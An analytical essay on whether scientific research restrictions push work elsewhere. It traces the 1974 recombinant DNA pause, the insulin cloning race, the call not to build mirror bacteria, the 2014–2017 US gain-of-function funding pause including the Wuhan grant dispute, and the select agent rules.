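In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July they published an open letter in *Science*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they asked scientists to hold off until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The request covered only two types of experiment, which Time's *DOOMSDAY* lists as those involving animal tumour viruses and those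 that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other work on recombinant DNA continued, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques.

About 150 scientists from around the world attended the conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos describing Asilomar as "incredibly messy and human", though people often hold it up as a model of scientific self-government. By his account, the participants began writing guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability.

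In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that built on the Asilomar agreement. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens. For riskier work they also required weakened bacteria and approved vectors, the small loops of DNA that carry a foreign gene into a cell. The NIH could enforce the guidelines only as a condition of its grants.

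The National Library of Medicine describes the 1974 pause as "universally observed". This is hard to verify because nobody inspected laboratories, but there is some support for it from outside the universities. Irving Johnson, a research executive at the drug company Eli Lilly, wrote in *Science* in 1983 that the company had also observed the pause until Asilomar, though no public funder could have forced it to.

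Several circumstances made the pause easy to keep. The methods were about a year old, so few laboratories anywhere could do the experiments, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. Funders also backed the request. In Britain, the Medical Research Council told its scientists to observe it, so anyone who carried on would have needed other funding and a journal willing to publish the results. The pause lasted only seven months, less time than it takes to equip a laboratory abroad. The letter also tied the pause to a conference, so scientists who waited might get a say in the rules that followed. No study has tried to separate these causes, and any one might have been enough.

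The same circumstances mean that the pause stopped little research. Only a handful of laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments in those seven months, and most of the work could resume afterwards. The leakage rate was probably close to zero, but the reduction in research was small and temporary. The pause gave biologists time to write rules.

### The race to clone insulin

The 1976 guidelines were a harder test because they had no end date and slowed research worth a great deal of money. People with diabetes then relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. If bacteria could make human insulin, it would be cheaper and easier to obtain. Three groups were trying to make it this way: one at the University of California, San Francisco, one at Harvard under Walter Gilbert, and Genentech, a new company with roots in the San Francisco group. Each dealt with the rules differently.

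In early 1977, Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene in San Francisco with a vector called pBR322. The NIH's advisers had recommended this vector, but the agency's director had not yet certified it, and the guidelines required both. Members of the laboratory reportedly learned of the problem in early February. On 19 March, after the department head had consulted a senior NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He then cloned the gene again with another vector, which the NIH certified on 18 April. His superiors announced the success at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

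The violation came out within months. In October The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the San Francisco scientists had admitted breaking the rules, and that others in the field were asking how they had worked so fast when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. The violation was therefore concealed for a short time, during which a reader of the scientific literature would have seen only a project that followed the rules. Rivals who knew how long the work should take were better placed to suspect otherwise.

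Breaking the safety rule probably did not add any danger, since the vector that Ullrich gave up was safer than the certified one, as well as technically better. The rule made him start again, which delayed the result by a couple of months and led him to repeat the experiment under slightly worse conditions. Regulators may accept such outcomes in order to have scientists wait for approval.

Gilbert's group followed the rules by working in laboratories that met them. It spent a year working on rat insulin in a P3 laboratory at MIT while Harvard finished building its own, according to The Harvard Crimson (1978). In July 1978 it produced bacteria that made rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The guidelines were stricter about human DNA, so the team went to Porton Down, an English government site known for germ warfare research, to try the work with the human gene.

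Gilbert says in an interview, the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, that the staff could sterilise the entire laboratory if an alarm went off. His team worked there for a month and failed. He explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert* that they had only one chance, and the gene they isolated turned out to come from a rat. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that dried rat DNA had apparently stuck to a glass tube or plate and mixed with the human material while the team was preparing for the trip. In response, Harvard's biohazards officer ordered researchers to clean their glassware in acid.

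The same newspaper article gives a different reason for the journey, that the experiment was possible only in Britain "because of less stringent regulations". This can be reconciled with Gilbert's account of gas masks and alarms, since a country can permit an experiment that is impractical elsewhere and still insist on tight containment. The risk of an accident depends on the laboratory, and Porton Down was far more secure than the one Gilbert had been borrowing at MIT, so the move served the purpose of the American rule even if it got around the rule's wording. In the terms used earlier, L for this experiment was 1, because work that could not go ahead in Massachusetts went ahead in England, and *k* was below 1 if the comparison is with an ordinary university laboratory.

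Genentech won. Its scientists built the gene chemically from the known sequence of the insulin protein, rather than taking it from human cells, and put it into *E. coli*, which produced human insulin in August 1978. According to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*, Harvard's scientists, who worked with cloned genes, faced more extensive legal restrictions. The rules were easier on synthetic DNA because a researcher who had built a gene knew exactly what was in it, whereas DNA copied from human tissue might contain something unexpected, such as a dormant virus. The people at Asilomar could welcome this substitution of synthetic genes for cloned ones.

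It is less clear that the rules caused Genentech to choose synthesis. A paper in the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes Genentech's success to its having different goals from the university departments. A small firm with no income had good reason to take the shortest route to a product, and it might have chosen synthesis under any rules. Genentech was also a private company, so the NIH's funding condition did not directly bind it. Johnson points out that work on commercial insulin began before there were any federal guidelines for large-scale production.

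None of the feared accidents happened. NIH scientists tested for danger by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus. The agency relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1979, and Johnson reports that other countries relaxed theirs too. Few scientists therefore made trips like Gilbert's, because within a few years most could do such experiments at home. If the danger had been real and the rules permanent, laboratories, and perhaps whole companies, would have had far more time to move to wherever the rules were least strict.

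### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. In principle, someone could build a bacterium with every molecule reversed. It would work like an ordinary one, but immune systems might not detect it, because they recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

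For a while, this project attracted funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design and build synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Chinese, German and European Union funders also supported related work. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that "everybody" at the workshop behind the American grants thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended.

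Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to look into the risks with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too and consulted other experts. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten life on Earth, but could not. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", as quoted in Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support such work.

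Some of the 38 were giving up their own plans, including the biochemists Michael Kay and Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 funding, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. A few months later, two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a statement against creating mirror life.

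There is no sign that anyone has picked up the abandoned work. In July 2026 BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reported no known group trying to build a mirror organism. Much of the evidence comes from people who issued the warning and hope that nobody is doing the work. They are also the most likely to hear of a rival project, since the field is small and the 38 worked in nine countries, including China. Their enquiries would not reveal a secret project, though it is hard to see who would want one at this stage.

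Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and most estimates put it 10 to 30 years away. The call has therefore stopped some early research and a long-term ambition, but it has not had to hold back anyone close to success. There is also little to gain from building one. The main practical use would be making mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly, but chemists can already make many mirror molecules directly. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concludes that better chemical methods could meet the medical need without mirror bacteria. A scientist who gives up mirror cells can therefore keep much of the useful science and most of the possible income, which was not true of a Harvard biologist trying to make human insulin in 1978.

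### What funders and governments have done

Private funders and advisory bodies have taken most of the formal steps so far. Ornes reports on UNESCO and the Sloan Foundation, and Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026) covers funders more widely. Renaissance Philanthropy announced its refusal in November 2025, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life* in March 2026.

| Body | Step | Who has to comply |
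|---|---|---|
| Sloan Foundation, Renaissance Philanthropy and other US funders | Refuse to pay for research towards mirror organisms | Scientists who take their money |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Nobody has to stop; the guidance only flags the topic |
| UNESCO's bioethics committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
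| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Called for clear red lines and suggested a dedicated global forum | Nobody |

Apart from the US pathogen policy of July 2026, which a later section covers, governments have mostly sought advice. British officials held a round table in January 2025, and the resulting UK government note, *Mirror life*, urges regulators to distinguish single mirror molecules from anything that can reproduce itself. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium at once. He said it should be uncontroversial to ask people not to do research that leads directly to mirror life.

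The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges and adding government rules later, much as happened in the 1970s. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* puts more weight on which countries take part. It recommends involving China from the start, because an agreement among American allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This seems sensible because Chinese scientists have the skills to continue if others stop, although nobody has reported a Chinese effort to build a mirror cell.

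### Dissent and the mirror ribosome

Some experts doubt the danger. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that as a threat to humanity, mirror life was "about position 382 on my list". David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. Early computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggest instead that few existing antibiotics would be effective.

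The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 workshop held a range of views on the threat and said, among other things, that significant evidence for assessing it is missing. Some of the gaps look easy to fill. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, and which antibiotics bind to mirror targets, without making anything that reproduces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for these tests.

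These doubts matter for displacement because a scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated has less reason to hold back. Many scientists also protested against Berg's letter, but they had to wait only until a conference the following February. The mirror life warning set no end date. Under its terms, the work can resume only if someone produces convincing evidence of safety, which may never happen. The restraint may therefore have to last for decades, even after the experiment has become cheap.

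The immediate dispute is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins in a test tube, perhaps more efficiently than chemists can. Adamala and others would stop research short of building one, because they think the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks a mirror ribosome would still be far from a living cell and that the medical benefits justify trying to build one. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but told Ireland he could accept it if the builders never put it into a cell.

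Research of this kind was under way long before December 2024, so its continuation is not displacement. It would be relabelling only if someone who still wants a mirror cell were pursuing it under the name of drug development, and nobody has produced evidence of that. But the research brings a mirror cell closer, whatever the researchers intend. A funder that refuses only projects whose stated goal is a mirror organism would still pay for a mirror ribosome. Ireland reports that some of the American funders have gone further and want the synthetic biology they support to avoid enabling mirror life at all.

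## The US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 had already done the experiment, unlike the biologists who later gave up mirror bacteria. They wanted time to defend it and expected to resume their work. Less than two years after they resumed, the US government stopped funding such experiments. Critics have since argued that this pushed the work into less careful laboratories abroad, especially in Wuhan, China.

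### The bird flu experiments and the voluntary moratorium

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

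The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, first wanted the journals to leave out details that might help an attacker. In March 2012 it changed its mind and recommended publishing revised versions in full. The two team leaders and 37 colleagues had already announced, in January 2012, a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They also promised not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They then extended the pause and ended it in January 2013.

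The field's small size helped, as it had at Asilomar. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the board and later warned that the 2014 pause would send work overseas, estimates in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest gain-of-function research. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka had both signed, few others could have taken over the work.

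Late in 2012, three of the leading flu researchers argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming the experiments and that others were close. The voluntary moratorium ended about a month before the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its rules for funding the work, so scientists whose governments had already decided could restart a little earlier than those who depended on American money. That gap was too short to be a reason to move a laboratory, but a longer one would have been.

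Under the HHS rules, any project likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals needed approval from officials above the funding agency. The virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the research question. HHS extended the rules to H7N9, another bird flu, in August 2013.

### What the 2014 pause covered

In 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research. They mishandled live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1. That July a group of scientists who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens, pending a proper risk assessment. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, which replied that scientists could do such work safely.

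On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new money for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects "reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Scientists could still study the viruses as they occur in nature. Officials hoped to have a new policy in less than a year, but it took just over three years.

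The pause was a condition on funding, and it was fairly loose for work already in progress. In a November FAQ, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped the affected work under contracts but was relying on scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It also invited scientists with other funding to pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

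In other respects the pause was hard to get around. It applied to every federal agency, so a scientist whom the NIH turned down could not try the Department of Defense. It also covered federally funded work abroad. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, but two of his proposals, on H5 and H7 bird flu, were approved before the pause and then put on hold. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported in December 2017 that he hoped to resubmit them. This suggests that he had not done the studies with European money in the meantime.

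For flu, the pause could do more against accidents than against misuse. Gryphon Scientific, the company that assessed the risks for the government, told the NSABB (2016) that new flu experiments would give an attacker little extra information because the methods were already in print. It thought coronavirus experiments could still add a good deal. At the same meeting, Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, argued that ending the pause would set a precedent around the world. This was a prediction, and he did not report that any foreign funders had followed the American pause.

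### How many projects it stopped

Published accounts give the number of paused projects as either 18 or 21. The figure of 18 comes from the government's answers of November 2014, when the NIH had "initially identified" that many projects that might fall under the pause and had written to the scientists in charge. Officials warned that the number could change. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, gave the figure of 21 when he announced the end of the pause in December 2017, and said the agency had exempted 10 of them. It therefore looks like 18 was the first count and 21 the final one, although Collins did not explain the difference.

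TheBlaze (2017), citing *The New York Times*, reported which viruses the ten exempted projects studied, and Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* did the same for the other eleven. Neither is a strong source, but their project counts add up to Collins's total.

| | Influenza | MERS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted during the pause | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Still on hold in December 2017 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
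| Total | 13 | 8 | 21 |

Some of the exemptions came quickly because the first letters covered work that few people considered dangerous. KBIA (2014) reported that scientists complained to the NSABB within days of the announcement. Kanta Subbarao warned that the pause would stop the development of a small animal model for MERS during an outbreak. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital had received an order to stop projects that included tracking circulating flu viruses. The government clarified in November that it did not generally intend to stop such tracking. *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that by late December the NIH had let some MERS and flu studies resume, after a delay of about two months.

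The other eleven projects stayed on hold for three years. In December 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", and the scientists running those projects had to apply again. Discover noted that some of the research was already out of date. According to Epstein, two of the frozen projects went to the new review in 2018, and HHS approved both after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.

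The other nine projects never went through the review. Some may no longer have needed it, because the new definition was narrower. The pause had covered almost any project expected to make the three kinds of virus more harmful or transmissible, whereas the framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Other projects may have changed their methods or ended.

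The pause stopped so few projects that the leakage rate, L, depends on what happened to each one. If it stopped eleven, one that reappeared abroad would add 0.09 to L. Neither Collins nor Epstein mentions a project that continued with private or foreign money, though neither set out to trace them. No one stepped in on the scale of the American states and private donors who paid for stem cell research under Bush. Those donors hoped for cures, and the states also hoped to attract industry, whereas an experiment that might make bird flu more contagious offers a donor much less.

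### Did the work move to Wuhan?

The argument about Wuhan concerns one NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses might infect people. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do part of the work through a subaward. Scientists in Wuhan took one bat coronavirus as a "backbone" and gave it the spike proteins of others. The spike attaches to a host's cells. They then tested these hybrids, called chimeras, in mice engineered to carry the human version of the protein the spike attaches to.

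The NIH grant to EcoHealth must have begun in June 2014, four months before the pause, so the dates do not fit the idea that the pause moved this research elsewhere. The start date can be inferred from the grant's records, because EcoHealth filed its report on the fourth year in April 2018 and the budget years began on 1 June. These records conflict with Epstein's statement that the pause was in force when the NIH first issued the grant. The subaward was part of this grant and came under its conditions.

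The pause applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it, so sending the work to Wuhan would not have avoided it. In a 2016 letter to EcoHealth, which Judicial Watch (2022) published, the NIH's infectious disease institute wrote that the grant might include research covered by the pause. It singled out the part that tested how coronaviruses might pass between species, and refused to release the money for the year starting on 1 June until it had decided whether the pause applied.

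By then scientists in China had already built some of the chimeras, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. EcoHealth was proposing more, including some based on the MERS virus. The grant's managers referred the plans to an internal NIH committee, and together they concluded that the pause did not apply. But the NIH required the Wuhan scientists to stop, and EcoHealth to report it, if any chimera grew in culture to more than ten times the concentration of the backbone virus. When the NIH later renewed the grant, it decided that the 2017 framework did not apply either, and kept the same condition.

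Whether these decisions were right depends on the definition of gain-of-function research. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, head of the infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein thinks they were using the term differently: Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, which by Epstein's account the Wuhan work did, while Fauci meant research that required special review under the government's rules. The NIH had determined that the Wuhan work did not require this review. Epstein thinks it was entitled to make that decision, because the rules called for a judgement about what an experiment was likely to produce.

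Critics of the decision have two good points. The officials who managed the grant at first thought the pause might apply, and the NIH is unlikely to have set a limit on faster growth unless it thought faster growth was possible. But the pause covered only experiments that could reasonably be expected to strengthen a virus, and a growth limit is a sensible precaution even when that result is not expected. The rule also named "SARS viruses" without explaining whether related bat viruses counted, which left its scope open to further dispute.

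Whether the NIH was right that the pause did not cover the Wuhan experiments matters less for the question of displacement. If it was right, the pause never restricted the experiments, so they could not have been displaced work. If it was wrong, the government failed to enforce its own rule, and the work continued in the same place with the same funder. It would be relabelling if EcoHealth had described the experiments differently to escape the rule, but the letter and emails show that officials reviewed the planned experiments and decided that the rule did not cover them. The pause's known effects on this grant were a threat to withhold money and a new safety condition, both weak forms of restraint.

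The idea that halted American projects restarted in Wuhan also has a problem, because there was little or no paused SARS work to move there. In the breakdown above, none of the 21 paused projects was a SARS project, though a coronavirus project listed under MERS may have included some SARS work.

The pause could still have encouraged Chinese agencies to fund more of this research themselves. Testing that would require figures for their spending on such experiments before and after October 2014. The dispute over the EcoHealth grant does not provide those figures because it concerns American funding.

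The concern about safety abroad has better support than the claim about relocation. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, worked with Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan institute on a chimera that combined a bat coronavirus with the original SARS virus. His team did the experiments in Chapel Hill at biosafety level 3, which in Kawaoka's laboratory meant respirators and two pairs of gloves. Shi's laboratory continued to grow bat coronaviruses at the less strict level 2, and Baric later told Congress that this was irresponsible. He worries that American restrictions could move virology to countries with weaker rules.

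If research did move to such a laboratory, *k* could be well above 1, depending on the destination. Fouchier told the NSABB that the precautions at his Dutch laboratory reduced the risk from low to very low. A project that moved there might be no more dangerous than one in Wisconsin.

Epstein finds no definitive evidence for or against a laboratory origin of COVID-19. A laboratory origin would show that work in Wuhan was dangerous, but it would not show that the American pause had moved the work there.

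### Counting gain-of-function papers

If the pause moved research abroad, the shift might show up in the scientific literature. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes closest to mapping the field. The team used machine learning to search a large database of biomedical papers for experiments that add or remove a pathogen's abilities. They found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022. About 53% had an author at a US institution and 21% had one at a Chinese institution. A joint paper counts for both countries, and Americans worked with Chinese institutions more often than with those of any other foreign country.

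The map shows that the United States did a large part of this research and that China also did a good deal. It cannot show the effect of the pause, mainly because it gives only one total per country for all 22 years. A shift from the United States to China after 2014 would look the same as a steady division of the work.

It also covers far more than the pause did. The papers concern every kind of pathogen, and nearly a third are about bacteria. Experiments that weakened a pathogen were nearly twice as common as those that strengthened one. Only 2% of the papers involved infecting ferrets, the method that started the controversy.

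Suppose each of the eleven projects paused for three years would have produced two papers a year. That makes 66 papers, less than 1% of the total. Even if all of them had moved abroad, the US share would have changed by less than one percentage point. The classification is too rough to detect a change that small. When specialists checked a sample of the papers the program had selected, only 58% met the definition. The search also covered only work in English, and companies may not publish their work at all.

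A better test would follow each of the 21 projects and compare them with similar flu and coronavirus projects that the pause did not affect. It would also count the papers published each year by the few foreign laboratories that could have taken over the work. No study appears to have done this or otherwise estimated the pause's causal effect on where scientists do gain-of-function research, so the leakage rate is unknown. Twenty-one projects are probably too few to estimate it precisely, but following them could show whether any had moved.

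### Experiments that researchers dropped

There is better evidence that some research stopped. Seema Lakdawala, a flu virologist, searched the NIH's freezers for misplaced samples in 2014 and found the atmosphere close to a witch hunt. When she opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015, she cut back her work with dangerous pathogens. Two years later, the university's safety officers mistook weakened flu viruses for regulated ones and brought the police to confiscate them. She told Undark that virologists now avoid experiments that may be important for public health.

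The pause also stopped work it was not meant to cover. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois had a grant on hold for a few months, though he describes his flu strain as low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to halt all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, and suspects that reviewers misunderstood the work. Such losses reduce research activity without reducing much risk, so counting only papers or projects would make a restriction look more effective than it was.

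In experiments by Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University, ferrets sometimes caught H7N9 from animals in neighbouring cages, and the virus picked up new mutations. In 2018 he proposed to put those mutations into H7N9 and test whether they made it more contagious. After a three-year review under the framework that followed the pause, the NIH refused and allowed him to use only a weakened strain. He found that the mutations changed the virus in laboratory dishes, but he still does not know whether they would help it spread. He told Undark that he is no longer conducting or planning gain-of-function research.

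Sutton's case involves both substitution and reduction. The weakened strain was safer and answered part of the question, but nobody has answered the rest. The framework worked as it should in the view of people who thought the full experiment too dangerous. Sutton thinks the missing result would have helped health officials recognise a dangerous strain.

Another scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied to the NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened version of the COVID-19 virus. The HHS committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The scientist pointed out that other countries do not have these rules, and wondered who would do the work instead and under what rules. Neither this scientist nor Sutton described a foreign laboratory that had taken up the abandoned work.

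These accounts come from scientists who dislike the rules and were willing to talk about it, so they may not be typical. The politics of COVID-19 also partly influenced several of the later decisions. According to Undark, Sutton's reviewers were nervous about the suspicion of a laboratory leak, so the 2014 pause does not fully explain what he gave up.

Epstein counts only four projects that went to review in the seven years after 2017: the two frozen projects that HHS approved in 2018, one from 2019 that received money only for its less risky parts, and one from 2024 that HHS turned down. The last two resemble the cases of Sutton and the anonymous scientist. Four is about what one would expect if researchers had stopped proposing dangerous experiments, but Imperiale told Undark that such experiments had always been rare.

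But in a survey by Gillum and colleagues that Epstein cites, 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered the question said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, but the answers still imply that dozens of institutions did such research, while there was less than one review a year. Epstein suggests that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research that should have been reviewed never was.

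If the second explanation is right, the work continued in the United States with federal money, under descriptions that did not trigger a review. Some of this could be relabelling, and some could be honest disagreement about what an experiment was likely to produce, as with the Wuhan grant. The survey did not cover what the experiments were, so it cannot settle the matter. Later US rules, including a 2025 executive order and the 2026 ban, changed the definition again.

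### Where laboratory staff go when funding stops

Even if no project moved as a whole, the people who knew how to do the work might have left and continued it elsewhere. No study has followed the staff of the paused projects, but there is good evidence on what happens when NIH money runs out for other reasons. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines the NIH's most common type of grant, which lasts four to five years and then needs renewing. It covers only grants that the agency renewed, and more than a fifth of these had a gap of over 30 days before the new money arrived.

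One study used tax, earnings and census records to compare staff at laboratories that had a gap in grant funding with staff at similar laboratories that did not. In laboratories that depended on a single grant of the type studied, a gap raised the chance that a staff member would no longer be working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. About half of these additional people seemed to have left the country for good, since they did not appear in the 2020 census. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6 points, and about 70% of those additional people had left the country.

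For every 100 people in such laboratories, a funding gap led about three more to stop working in the United States, one or two of whom went abroad. Most did not carry on their research elsewhere. About 87% of the extra departures, and 96% of those among trainees, were people who then published less. If the pause affected virology laboratories in the same way, the loss of funding would have ended more research careers than it moved abroad.

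The comparison is indirect because Tham and colleagues studied administrative delays, after which the money always came. The pause lasted three years, but it removed funding for particular experiments rather than for whole laboratories. This probably made people less likely to leave, since laboratories in the study with more than one grant of this type showed no effect. A flu laboratory that lost one project could often have kept its staff busy on another. But a scientist who left because a particular experiment was banned might be more determined to continue it abroad than one who left because a salary had stopped.

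Among staff who stopped working in the United States because of a funding gap, nearly all the foreign-born left the country, compared with about 30% of the American-born. If a funding restriction spreads skills abroad, it probably does so mainly through young foreign scientists who go home. They know the techniques, but few could set up a high-containment laboratory. University faculty, who could lead one, showed no measurable change in where they worked.

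## US pathogen rules since 2002 and the 2026 gain-of-function ban

Since 2002, anyone in the United States who holds certain dangerous pathogens, including those that cause anthrax and Ebola, has needed the government's approval, whoever pays for the work. The 2014 pause, by contrast, applied only to federal money, so a virologist who lost funding could legally have done the same experiments with a private donor's money. Evidence from the 2002 law's first years doesn't show that it pushed more research abroad than a funding condition does, even though scientists can avoid it only by leaving the country, switching to another organism or breaking it. However, a surge of federal money at the same time makes the law's own effect hard to isolate.

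### The select agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and had ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. No law prohibited him from owning them, but he had used a false letterhead and eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the American controls to this case. In 1996 Congress told health officials to draw up a list of "select agents", and from April 1997 laboratories had to register if they shipped or received one.

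Laboratories that only stored a listed pathogen did not have to register. After letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five of them in 2001, the FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories had anthrax, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set a prison term of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred some people, such as those convicted of serious crimes, from handling select agents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 required every laboratory that held a select agent to register, allow inspections and submit its staff to background checks. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and the government had approved over 13,000 people.

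These rules license research on the listed pathogens rather than forbidding it. They were meant to keep the pathogens away from people like Harris, so any fall in legitimate research would have been a side effect.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2002

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. They counted papers and authors, and mapped which organisations published together. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which commonly causes hospital infections but is not covered by the rules.

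Research on both regulated pathogens grew. Scientists published more papers a year, new authors joined faster, and more organisations took part. Many of the new authors soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees.

The government greatly increased funding after the anthrax letters, so one would expect growth. The number of papers the money produced is more interesting.

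| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues estimate that the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, although no new rules applied to that research. If the cost of anthrax research had risen only as fast as that of *Klebsiella* research, $1 million would have bought about 11 papers after 2002 instead of 3. For Ebola, it would have bought about 9 instead of 6. This leaves a nearly fourfold increase for anthrax and an increase of about one and a half times for Ebola that need another explanation.

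The rules explain some of it. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that laboratories had spent research money on security cameras, guards and walls. Some scientists said their work took twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said she got clearance for the highest-security area in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 newcomers needed six to nine months before they could enter even a less secure laboratory to train.

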